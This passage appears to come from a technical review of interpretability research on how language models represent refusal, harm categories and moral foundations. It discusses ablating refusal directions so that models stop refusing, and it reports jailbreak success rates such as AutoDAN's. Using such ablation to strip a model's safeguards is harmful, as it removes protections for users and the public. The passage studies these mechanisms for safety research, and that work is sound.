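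The stronger evidence comes from a test of independence. Wollschläger and colleagues first found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Removing it still weakened the difference-in-means direction in later layers, because those layers compute their output from the altered activations. So they set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions $v$ and $r$ meet it if removing one leaves the other equally present at every layer $l$:

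$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(\tilde{x}^{(l)}_{-r}, v)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{-v}$ is the activation after removing $v$. Two directions that overlap with one true direction, as in the example, would fail this test.

Several refusal directions came close to passing the test. Removing any one of them lowered refusals more than removing a random direction did, although each new direction was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one.

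These directions may be less distinct than they look, because the researchers optimised all of them using the same target answers, which they had produced with the help of the difference-in-means direction. An optimiser can also find directions that ordinary prompts never use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by searching for text that would reduce one of the independent directions, and they found some. Text can therefore affect that direction, but because they searched for the effect on purpose, it remains unclear how much the direction matters on ordinary requests.

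### Whether one direction and many directions conflict

The results of Arditi and colleagues and of Wollschläger and colleagues can both be right. Suppose a model adds two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, and refuses when the total is above 5. A harmful request has $a = 3$ and $b = 3$, which total 6, and a harmless one has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$. Removing $a$ from the harmful request leaves 3, so the model answers. Adding 4 to $a$ on the harmless request gives a total of 6, so the model refuses. The same holds for $b$, so either signal would appear necessary and sufficient for refusal to a researcher who tested only that one. For a more alarming request, with $a = 6$ and $b = 6$, the model would still refuse after one signal was removed but would answer after both were, which fits the larger effect of removing several directions in Gemma 2 2B.

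The 2024 experiments remain valid, but they did not show that the "single direction" is the only one. The claim also applies only to refusals on safety grounds, since Joad and colleagues found that models still refused many unclear or impossible requests after a safety direction was removed.

Refusal looks simple in large part because researchers count each reply as either a refusal or an answer, so any intervention that changes the outcome seems to do the same thing. Differences appear when they look at how the model refuses, or at the activations behind the refusal. In that sense, the model can behave as if refusal had one control even though its activations contain many refusal directions.

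Researchers still disagree about whether different refusal directions share an underlying mechanism. Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of their directions to a shared core of features, while Wollschläger and colleagues describe distinct mechanisms. One way to test this would be to break the independent directions down into SAE features. If the same features appeared in all of them, the mechanisms would be less separate than the independence test suggests.

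The category of harm may affect a model's recognition of harm more than its decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do.

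## What harm categories share and whether they form a tree

A model's harmfulness directions for fraud and self-harm overlap but also differ. The overlap could explain why refusal training on one kind of request changes how a model handles others, and the differences could explain why it affects some kinds more than others. Under some assumptions, we can calculate how much the categories share from the cosines between their directions.

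### From a cosine to a shared part

Write the direction for category $c$ as a shared harm component plus a category residual:

$$v_c = g + r_c$$

Assume that every residual is perpendicular to $g$, that the residuals of different categories are perpendicular to one another, and that all residuals have the same length $|r|$. For two categories $a$ and $b$, three of the four products then vanish:

$$v_a \cdot v_b = g \cdot g + g \cdot r_b + r_a \cdot g + r_a \cdot r_b = |g|^2$$

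Each direction has a squared length of $|g|^2 + |r|^2$, so

$$\cos(v_a, v_b) = \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + |r|^2}$$

The cosine is therefore the fraction of each direction's squared length that the two categories share. In the first section's example, fraud was (4, 3, 0) and self-harm was (4, 0, 3), so $|g|^2 = 16$, $|r|^2 = 9$ and the cosine is 16/25, or 0.64. Even at a cosine of 0.9, the residual is a third as long as the shared part.

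Real directions break these assumptions. Related categories may have overlapping residuals, which would raise their cosine, and researchers look for this when they search for groups. Estimating $g$ as the average of $k$ category directions also forces the residuals to add up to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular. If the residuals have equal lengths, their average pairwise cosine is $-1/(k-1)$, which is −0.1 for 11 categories and −1 for two.

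Also, $g$ contains everything the directions share, whether or not it has to do with harm. If a researcher compares every category with the same pool of harmless prompts, whatever is peculiar to that pool ends up in $g$. The same problem made a cosine of 0.5 between two kinds of refusal hard to interpret.

Measurements on ordinary concepts give an idea of how large the error is. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The average cosine between a concept and its parent, such as dog and mammal, was about 0.72. The difference between child and parent, called the residual, was almost perpendicular to the parent. Siblings' residuals had a cosine of about −0.30 with one another, which implies a cosine of roughly 0.37 between siblings. If the residuals were perpendicular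 to one another, the cosine between siblings would be about $0.72^2$, or 0.52.

### Fifty-five probes that nearly coincide

Shah and colleagues looked for a shared part among their 55 probes, one for each CatQA subcategory. They collected the probes' weight vectors at each layer and applied singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for the most squared length (or energy) across all the vectors, then the best direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the energy along the $k$-th direction, the first $m$ directions together hold this share of the total:

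$$E_m = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_m^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the first direction held at least 95% of the energy at every layer except the second to last. Its share was lower in Qwen2-7B-Instruct. If the Llama probes met the assumptions above, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.95 when the first direction held 95% of the energy.

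The words that the probes score highest also suggest that the probes are nearly the same. Shah and colleagues scored words from a large set of web text and listed the top ten for several probes. The lists for the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the". The remaining word was "terrorism" for weapons and "hardware" for data theft.

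Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a nearly one-dimensional space, but their method would probably have given their 55 probes a large shared component in any case. Each probe learned to separate ten CatQA questions from the same ten everyday instructions, so all of them could rely on the same cue, such as CatQA's question style.

They also did not subtract the average weight vector before the decomposition. Suppose four probes have the weights (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (10, −1, 0) and (10, 0, −1). The first direction holds 400 of the 404 units of energy, or 99%. After subtracting the average, (10, 0, 0), the remaining energy splits equally between two directions. The 99% reflects the size of the average and doesn't measure how the four probes differ.

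A model's information about harm can also have more than one dimension even when a set of probes is one-dimensional. When Shah and colleagues retrained their probes after ablation, accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87 in Llama and stayed at about 0.89 in Qwen2. Like the first set, the retrained probes in Llama mostly shared one direction, which held at least 84% of their energy at every layer. So the harmful and harmless prompts differed along at least two directions, and the first set of probes had mostly found one of them.

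Shah and colleagues found that steering Llama along the dominant direction raised the share of safe responses to JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from 0.89 to as much as 1.00. It also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreaks, from 0.94 to 0.50. In Qwen2, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. The direction may mix harm with question style, so we can't tell from these results which of the two caused the improvement in Llama.

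Shah and colleagues also tested whether the probes' groupings match CatQA's categories. They clustered the 55 weight vectors with k-means, which groups nearby points, and compared the clusters with those 11 categories. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The index averaged 0.0003 across Llama's 32 layers and never exceeded 0.072.

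This is the most direct evidence against a tree that follows CatQA's categories. The large shared part can't explain it, because k-means depends only on the distances between points. But the probes were poorly suited to the test. Each was trained to distinguish a single subcategory from harmless instructions, so its training did not favor weights that capture how phishing differs from ransomware. With so few prompts per probe, much of the difference between their weights may also be noise.

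### What is left after removing general harm

Park and colleagues avoided several of these problems by using the matched prompt pairs and category residuals described in the first section. They used 100 pairs for each category, including 20 from each of its subcategories, and a separate set of 100 pairs for the general direction. They computed residuals for all 11 CatQA categories at every layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

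Park and colleagues tested whether a residual contains only the topic, such as computers in the case of malware, or also carries information about harm. They used the reply inversion task from the previous section, in which a model answers "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. They added a residual to the activations at the tokens of 100 everyday instructions and counted how many more "Certainly" answers the model gave.

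The effects fell into three groups:

| Effect on judgements of harm | Category residuals |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller but positive | child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near the baseline | malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; financial advice |

The models ranked the categories in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. Results on a second set of 100 instructions were similar.

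A single general direction therefore doesn't hold all of a model's information about harm. The weak categories also serve as a partial control. Adding their directions at the same strength hardly changed the answers, so the large effects for hate and adult content don't come only from disturbing the activations.

The prompt pairs may explain some of the ranking. The cannabis and tomato prompts in the first section differ only in the crop. In the hate pair, one prompt asks for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman and the other asks for a post celebrating the group's contributions. These prompts differ in tone as well as harm, so the residual for hate may include general hostility. The models would then agree partly because they were all given the same kinds of pairs.

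The ranking may also depend on the mix of categories used to compute the general direction. At least five of the 11 categories (illegal activity, malware, economic harm, fraud and privacy violation) mostly concern practical wrongdoing such as theft and hacking. If these five share a component, the general direction will include much of it, and removing that direction would take more of the harm signal out of fraud than out of hate or adult content. That would be indirect evidence that the five belong together, but Park and colleagues do not report the cosines between residuals that could confirm it.

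They also do not report the residuals' original lengths. They scaled every residual to a fixed fraction of the general direction's length before adding it, so one that is tiny in ordinary activations was added at the same strength as a large one. The experiment shows what residuals can do, but not how much they contribute when a model reads an ordinary request.

Park and colleagues then found that adding the residuals sometimes makes models refuse harmless requests. The models differed more in which residuals were strongest, with rank correlations of 0.80 between Gemma and Llama, 0.75 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.59 between Llama and Qwen. The adult content residual produced the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

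Within each model, residuals that made requests look more harmful usually caused more refusals, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. In Qwen, however, adding the hate residual raised judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but produced refusals only 1.0% of the time. Adding the illegal activity residual raised judgements of harm by 5.1 points and produced refusals 7.1% of the time.

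This is further evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It also suggests that models of similar size represent harms alike but differ in which harms lead to refusal, perhaps because their developers trained them on different examples. Part of the difference may be a measurement error, since Park and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and would have missed refusals worded differently.

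In their last experiment, they added a residual at the last token of a harmless instruction, at one layer only, and measured the cosine between the activations in later layers and the general harm direction. The residual is perpendicular to the general direction at the layer where they added it, but in later layers most residuals moved the activation towards general harm, and moved it further than random perpendicular directions did. The effect grew with steering strength and was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

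A layer can copy information from one direction to another. Suppose the first number in an activation represents general harm and the second represents hate. If a later layer adds half of the second number to the first, (0, 3) becomes (1.5, 3). A model could build part of its general harm signal this way, by detecting particular kinds of harm and then combining those signals. It might combine them through intermediate categories, as in a tree, or add each one directly to the general signal.

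### Reading the category from a harmful request

It is fairly easy to tell from a model's activations which kind of harm a request involves, which suggests that harm categories differ more than slightly. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* trained the ten-category probe introduced in the first section on 10,583 harmful prompts, and the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.937 on 982 new ones. The activations came from the last prompt token at block 22 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 28 layers. Shuffling the labels lowered the score to 0.497, the level of guessing.

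Every prompt was harmful, so a general harm signal could not have helped this probe much in telling the harms apart. Its good scores are therefore strong evidence that the model keeps more than a single harm signal. They are compatible with the nearly identical weights of Shah and colleagues' 55 probes, which separated each kind of harm from harmless instructions rather than from other harms.

But the probe may largely be detecting topic rather than harm, since later layers improved its first-layer score by only about 0.034. There were also no harmless prompts on the same topics, so the probe could identify a category such as "guns and illegal weapons" simply because its prompts mention guns. Park and colleagues' matched pairs are better evidence that some category-specific information concerns harm.

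The ten labels also overlap. About half of the test prompts (500 of 982) fall under criminal planning, and many of these must also fall under categories such as violence or controlled substances. The probe treats the ten labels as a flat list, so we can't infer from its accuracy whether any category is a subcategory of another.

### What counts as a tree

For CatQA, nesting would mean that each subcategory's direction is the sum of three perpendicular parts:

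$$v_s = g + c_{k(s)} + u_s$$

Here $k(s)$ is the category that subcategory $s$ belongs to. The direction for phishing would consist of a part for general harm, a part for fraud, and a part specific to phishing. The fraud part must be the same for phishing, identity theft and the other subcategories of fraud, and perpendicular to the corresponding part for malware or physical harm.

Suppose the squared lengths of the three parts are 5, 3 and 2, so each direction has a squared length of 10. Phishing and identity theft share the general part and the fraud part, so their cosine is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8. Phishing and ransomware share only the general part, so their cosine is 5/10 = 0.5. After removing the general part, the first pair has a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6 and the second has a cosine of 0.

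Other arrangements give different patterns:

| Arrangement | Squared lengths (general, category, subcategory) | Cosine within a category | Cosine across categories | Within, after removing the general part | Across, after removing the general part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept of harm | 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | nothing left | nothing left |
| Shared part but no categories | 5, 0, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
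| Categories but no shared part | 0, 8, 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Unrelated subcategories | 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 5, 3, 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Saying that harm categories cluster is a much weaker claim than saying they nest, since clustering requires only that some directions lie closer together than others. Clustering algorithms return clusters even when the data contain no real groups, and some always return a tree.

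Suppose harms A and B have a cosine of 0.8, B and C also have 0.8, and A and C have 0.5. These harms form a chain, with B between A and C, rather than a tree. In a tree with parts of equal size, like the one above, the two lowest of any three cosines must be equal, because two of the harms share a branch and the third is equally far from both. Here the two lowest are 0.5 and 0.8. An algorithm might still group B with A or with C, but neither grouping fits all three cosines.

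Real harms could easily form chains. For example, phishing is a kind of fraud but also a kind of cybercrime, which CatQA lists under illegal activity, so a model might place phishing between the two.

### How ordinary concepts nest

The main theory of nested directions comes from research on everyday words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, which compares the final activation with a vector for each word to choose the next one. (This is not the Park who studied category residuals.) In the paper, one concept is subordinate to another if every word for the first is also a word for the second. For example, mammal is subordinate to animal.

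Their argument starts from what a direction for "animal" should do. Adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't change the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. If it did, it would represent a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". Adding a vector $\ell$ changes the log-odds between two words by

$$\ell \cdot (w_{\text{mammal}} - w_{\text{bird}})$$

where each $w$ is a word's vector. For the odds to stay the same, this product must be zero, so the animal direction must be perpendicular to the difference between mammals and birds. By the same reasoning, the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part:

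$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

For harm, this would mean that a general harm direction makes a request look more harmful without making it look more like fraud than malware.

Park, Choe and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet in Gemma-2B, and found similar results in Llama-3-8B. They first applied whitening, a transformation that spreads the word vectors equally in every direction. As predicted, the difference between a concept and its parent was almost perpendicular to the parent. When they added the direction from plants to animals, the log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1, while the log-odds of reptiles against mammals changed by −0.06 on average.

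*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that the perpendicular directions are nearly inevitable. It reports that the original code produces the same geometry for made-up categories of unrelated objects and for word vectors from an untrained model. Joy and sadness also came out perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

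A child's difference from its parent can be perpendicular to the parent even when the parent category is meaningless. Suppose six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we group the first three into an arbitrary category. If the category's vector is their average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), then the first word minus the category is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Whitening pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular and equal in length, as in this example, and in spaces with thousands of dimensions most vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway.

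Park, Choe and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. When they shuffled the word vectors, which destroys their meaning, the perpendicular pattern remained as long as each child's words were a subset of its parent's. When they instead estimated every concept from an independent 70% sample of its words, the pattern remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones, where the cosine was about −0.2.

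Similarity between siblings, meaning concepts with the same parent, seems to be a better test. Siblings had substantial cosine similarity in the real vectors but were nearly perpendicular after shuffling. So evidence for a tree of harms should rest mainly on whether phishing and identity theft share something beyond general harm. The residuals being perpendicular to the general direction would mean little, especially since Park and colleagues' formula guarantees it.

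Even a real tree may not mean that a model has any special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other in text more often. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear together and $P_i$ is the probability of word $i$, they assume that

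$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j} \approx f(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree})$$

where $f$ is positive and falls with distance. From this they prove that, in word vectors built from such statistics, the directions of greatest variation separate large branches first and smaller ones later. For living things, one direction separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in word2vec, a simple method for making word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's word vectors.

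The same could happen with harms. News reports about phishing probably mention identity theft more often than self-harm, so a model could place phishing and identity theft close together just by learning which words appear together. This grouping could still affect how safety training spreads between harms, but it would reflect which subjects people write about together and might not reflect any judgement about what makes the acts wrong.

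Most of this research concerns word vectors, and Park, Choe and colleagues describe the geometry of a model's internal layers as an open problem. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) did test the internal layers of four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each level of the tree, they fitted a separate linear map from the representation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan. They then tested the maps on branches left out of training. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

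In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right parent for 68% of places, 72% of organisms and 93% of organisations. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the direction for one parent with the direction for another in the model's activations, the model favoured the new parent in 67% of cases for places and 57% for both organisms and organisations. Middle layers can therefore represent trees that affect a model's answers, but none of the five subject areas in the study involved harm.

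### Testing for a tree in CatQA

No study of harm directions has shown that harm categories form a tree. Shah and colleagues came closest to testing this with their comparison to CatQA's categories, and they found no match. Park and colleagues showed that categories have residuals but didn't report whether related ones share anything. The ten-category probe shows only that categories are distinguishable.

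Other studies report clusters without arranging them into a tree. Joad and colleagues found two groups of refusal directions, and the next section describes clusters of moral foundations. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) found six clusters in the prompts of several safety benchmarks, with a silhouette score of 0.472. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer prompts are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. These clusters come from the prompts themselves, so harmful requests can form groups before any chat model has processed them.

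A decisive test would need a direction for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, computed from matched pairs like those Park and colleagues used. This would give 110 pairs of directions within the same category and 1,375 across categories. If the categories form a tree, cosines should be higher within categories than across them, even after the general part is removed from each direction. Randomly reassigning subcategories to categories would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

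Noise would need correcting, because it makes related directions look less alike. If two estimates of the same direction from different prompts have a cosine of 0.8, a true cosine of 0.8 between two subcategories will look like about 0.64. Park and colleagues' 20 pairs per subcategory may be too few to avoid this error.

Researchers should also estimate parent and child directions from different data, because a parent computed from its own children will tend to resemble them. For example, they could compute a fraud direction from four of its subcategories and check whether the fifth lies closer to it than to the directions of the other ten categories. They should also look for trees other than CatQA's, since its categories partly reflect company policies. Weapons and weapon making, for instance, might share a branch even though CatQA separates them. The condition on sets of three cosines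 can detect such a tree without assuming CatQA's grouping.

The result could depend on the layer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that violence becomes detectable as harmful at about layer 9 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but social stereotypes only at about layer 19. A test at layer 12 might find the two unrelated only because the model had not yet processed the stereotypes far enough. Directions also change across layers. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), self-harm directions from adjacent layers had average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92, but those from the first and last thirds of the layers had average cosines of only 0.14 to 0.38. Comparisons between categories therefore need to use the same layer, and the whole test should be repeated at every layer.

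To test whether the tree reflects harm or topic, researchers could run the same analysis on the harmless twins alone. If harmless questions about tax refunds and email security form the same tree as requests involving fraud and malware, the model may be grouping requests by topic. Word2vec vectors would provide a second comparison, given Nava and Wyart's results.

Finally, the tree should predict the effects of changing the model. Removing the fraud part should weaken the model's recognition of harm in phishing, identity theft and other kinds of fraud, but leave malware mostly unchanged. Removing only the phishing part should affect phishing alone, and removing the general part should affect every harm category. Measuring harm judgements and refusals separately would also show whether any tree found in the model's recognition of harm also applies to its refusals. Park and colleagues' results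 for Qwen give some reason to doubt that it does.

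## Whether models' moral categories match those of moral psychology

CatQA's categories come from company policies, so a model that doesn't arrange harmful requests in the same tree could still group wrongs in some other way. Language models learn from what people write, so they may have picked up a human grouping. Moral psychologists have long disagreed about how people group wrongs, and each of the main theories predicts a different arrangement of directions inside a model.

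### Four theories of moral judgement

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that people have several distinct moral concerns, called foundations. Each supposedly evolved to deal with a different problem. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), for example, traces care to mammals' attachment to one another and sanctity to disgust at contamination. Psychologists study the foundations with vignettes, which are one-sentence descriptions of something a person does. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives these examples from a standard set by Clifford and colleagues:

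| Foundation | Concern | Example vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Care | suffering and cruelty | a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | cheating, justice and rights | a student copies a classmate's exam answers |
| Loyalty | duty to one's group | an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | respect for leaders and traditions | a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders |
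| Sanctity | purity and degradation, including of the body | a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it |
| Liberty | freedom from domination | a man tells his fiancée to switch to his political party |
| None (social norm only) | what is usual | someone uses an old rotary phone and won't buy a new one |

The original five foundations fall into two groups. As *Moral Foundations Predict Religious Orientations in New Zealand* explains, the individualizing foundations (care and fairness) concern how people are treated and what rights they have, while the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) concern what people owe to their communities. Liberty, a later addition, also protects individuals. If a model had learned this structure, it would have a direction for each foundation, and directions in the same group would have higher cosine similarity than directions in different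 groups.

The main rival is dyadic morality. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) proposed that people judge right and wrong with a single mental template, in which one party intentionally makes another suffer, and argued that people understand even seemingly harmless transgressions this way. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) argued that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it violates a norm, how bad it makes them feel and how much harm they perceive in it. Perceived harm depends on the observer's beliefs, so someone who believes that blasphemy damages souls perceives harm in it. The theory predicts that representations of different wrongs share a large component for perceived harm, with worse acts further along it.

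Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from game theory instead and treat morality as a set of solutions to seven problems of cooperation: helping family, supporting one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. A model that grouped moral concepts this way would have a separate direction for each of the seven. Theft would therefore be separate from unfair division, and sanctity would have no direction of its own.

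Elliot Turiel's social domain theory separates moral rules from conventions. Children typically say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the rules permitted it. The theory predicts a clear gap between moral violations and breaches of convention. It also differs from Moral Foundations Theory, which treats respect for authority as a moral concern, because a curfew might well count as a convention under Turiel's theory.

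### How distinct the foundations are in people

People's moral views divide less neatly into these five foundations than the list suggests. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the Foundations of Morality*, analysed 11,496 people's answers to the usual questionnaire. Statistical models with five factors, one per foundation, fitted the answers poorly, but a model with seven fitted well. In that model, care and fairness each remained a single factor, while the three binding foundations split into five: purity, sanctity, hierarchy, loyalty to clan and loyalty to country.

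Zakharin and Bates also found support for higher-level individualizing and binding factors and for a general factor, which together look much like a tree. But the general factor may partly reflect some people's habit of agreeing with every statement, just as a shared pool of harmless prompts can make unrelated harm directions look alike. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* calls the evidence for five foundations mixed but says that people distinguish norms about harm, fairness and loyalty.

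Schein and Gray reject separate foundations. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they argue that liberals and conservatives share one template of harm but disagree about what is harmful. Sanctity is the hardest case for them, because acts such as the one with the chicken seem to have no victim. In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray ran three studies on such acts and found that perceived harm explained much of the link between disgust and condemnation. In many cases, disgust no longer predicted condemnation once they accounted for perceived harm. This is good evidence that perceived harm and condemnation go together, but people may decide that an act is wrong first and look for a victim afterwards.

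Defenders of the foundations replied, also through SPSP, that reducing all of morality to harm would be simpler but may not be correct. *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning* reports a result that fits their view better. People's scores on a measure of rule-based moral reasoning that mostly concerns harm predicted how absolute wording affected their endorsement of the individualizing foundations, but not of the binding ones. If harm were behind every foundation, the scores should have mattered for all of them. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* objects to the template itself, because decades of research suggest that people categorise flexibly and according to context, without a fixed list of requirements such as an agent and a victim.

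Much of this literature comes from researchers who advocate a particular theory. For example, *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, a review that criticises the idea that purity is a separate moral foundation, states that its authors advocate dyadic morality.

Schein and Gray accept that people hold many different values, so both sides expect people to distinguish disloyalty from cheating. The two sides disagree about whether disloyalty and cheating seem wrong because people perceive harm in them.

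### Moral foundations in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the five original foundations in seven base models and their instruction-trained versions. All 14 models were open-weight and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini wrote new vignettes in the style of Clifford and colleagues' set, bringing the total to 1,325. People rated the new vignettes about as wrong as the originals.

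The difference-in-means direction for each foundation is the mean last-token activation on its vignettes minus the mean on vignettes from either the other foundations or the social-norm set. The care direction therefore separates laughing at an amputee from other moral wrongs in the first case, and from social-norm vignettes such as using an old phone in the second.

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on very different text, namely Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They projected each post onto the directions and compared, say, the care posts' scores with those of non-moral posts:

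$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

$W_1$ is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within a group. If care posts averaged 12 and non-moral posts averaged 10, and both sets of scores had the same shape and a spread of 5, the result would be 2/5 = 0.4.

In the base models, all five foundations were separable from non-moral text, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. So models learn something about each foundation from predicting text, before any training as assistants. Llorente-Saguer found that models also learn to recognize harmful requests before that training.

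The separation was modest, however. Authority was the most separable foundation, and in the median base model its direction ranked a random authority post above a random non-moral post only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For loyalty, the least separable, the figure was 56%. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because they come from the layer where it was greatest. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored below non-moral ones in a third of the layers on average.

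The strong result for authority is unexpected if authority counts as convention rather than morality. But the direction may be detecting a topic, since posts about authority presumably mention police, laws and parents more often than other posts do.

Instruction training changed the separation of the moral foundations unevenly. It raised the separation of care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and of sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but lowered the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B by between 0.09 and 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Safety training therefore has no single effect on how models represent morality, at least by this measure.

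Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire. Adding a foundation's direction raised agreement with statements about that foundation, and subtracting it lowered agreement, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The team searched all layers and kept the one with the strongest response in the expected direction, which makes success easier to find. The effect also varied greatly in strength. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, it was less than a fifth as strong for authority as for care. Steering lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 2.25 points in the 11 models the team checked.

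The next test was whether the directions affect more than this one questionnaire. Moving a model from authority towards care should make it favour values such as benevolence and give less weight to tradition and conformity. The models' answers moved in the predicted direction in about 76% of 84 comparisons, against 50% by chance. But some of these outcomes are averages of others, so there are fewer than 84 independent results. On a question about political views, only 4 of the 14 models moved as predicted.

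Sparse autoencoders showed finer distinctions within foundations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, different features responded to physical suffering and to emotional distress, although both belong to the care foundation. In the four models with suitable autoencoders, steering with the ten features closest to a foundation's direction usually had a larger effect than steering with the direction itself. A foundation may therefore be a collection of narrower concepts.

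The models did not arrange the foundations into the individualizing and binding groups. When Yu and colleagues measured how well posts from one foundation could be separated from posts from another, three patterns appeared:

- Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models.
- Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.
- Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models, including from its supposed partners, loyalty and authority.

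In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the separation was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but only 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Most models had care and sanctity each on their own, with fairness, loyalty and authority in between. Yu and colleagues suggest that training models to comply may have drawn the middle three together. Compliance training can't be the whole explanation, though, because six base models also had the fairness pattern. The only exceptions to that pattern were the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B.

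Yu and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which the relations between foundations vary between societies and the two groups don't always appear, so this mismatch doesn't make the models' arrangement foreign to human moral thinking.

### Six probes on smaller models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used a different contrast, pairing each sentence that had moral content with a neutral sentence of similar topic, length and structure. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 32 of these pairs for each of the six foundations, including liberty. The study covered three base models from the OLMo family with up to 7 billion parameters.

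At layer 7 of the smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, the probes' directions had these cosines:

| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 1 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 1 | 0.30 |
| Sanctity | | | | | | 1 |

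The average cosine is 0.26, so the six directions are clearly different but share a component. By the yardstick from the previous section, this component would account for about a quarter of each direction's squared length. But its size depends on the method. At the first layer, the average cosine was 0.41 with difference-in-means and 0.22 with probes.

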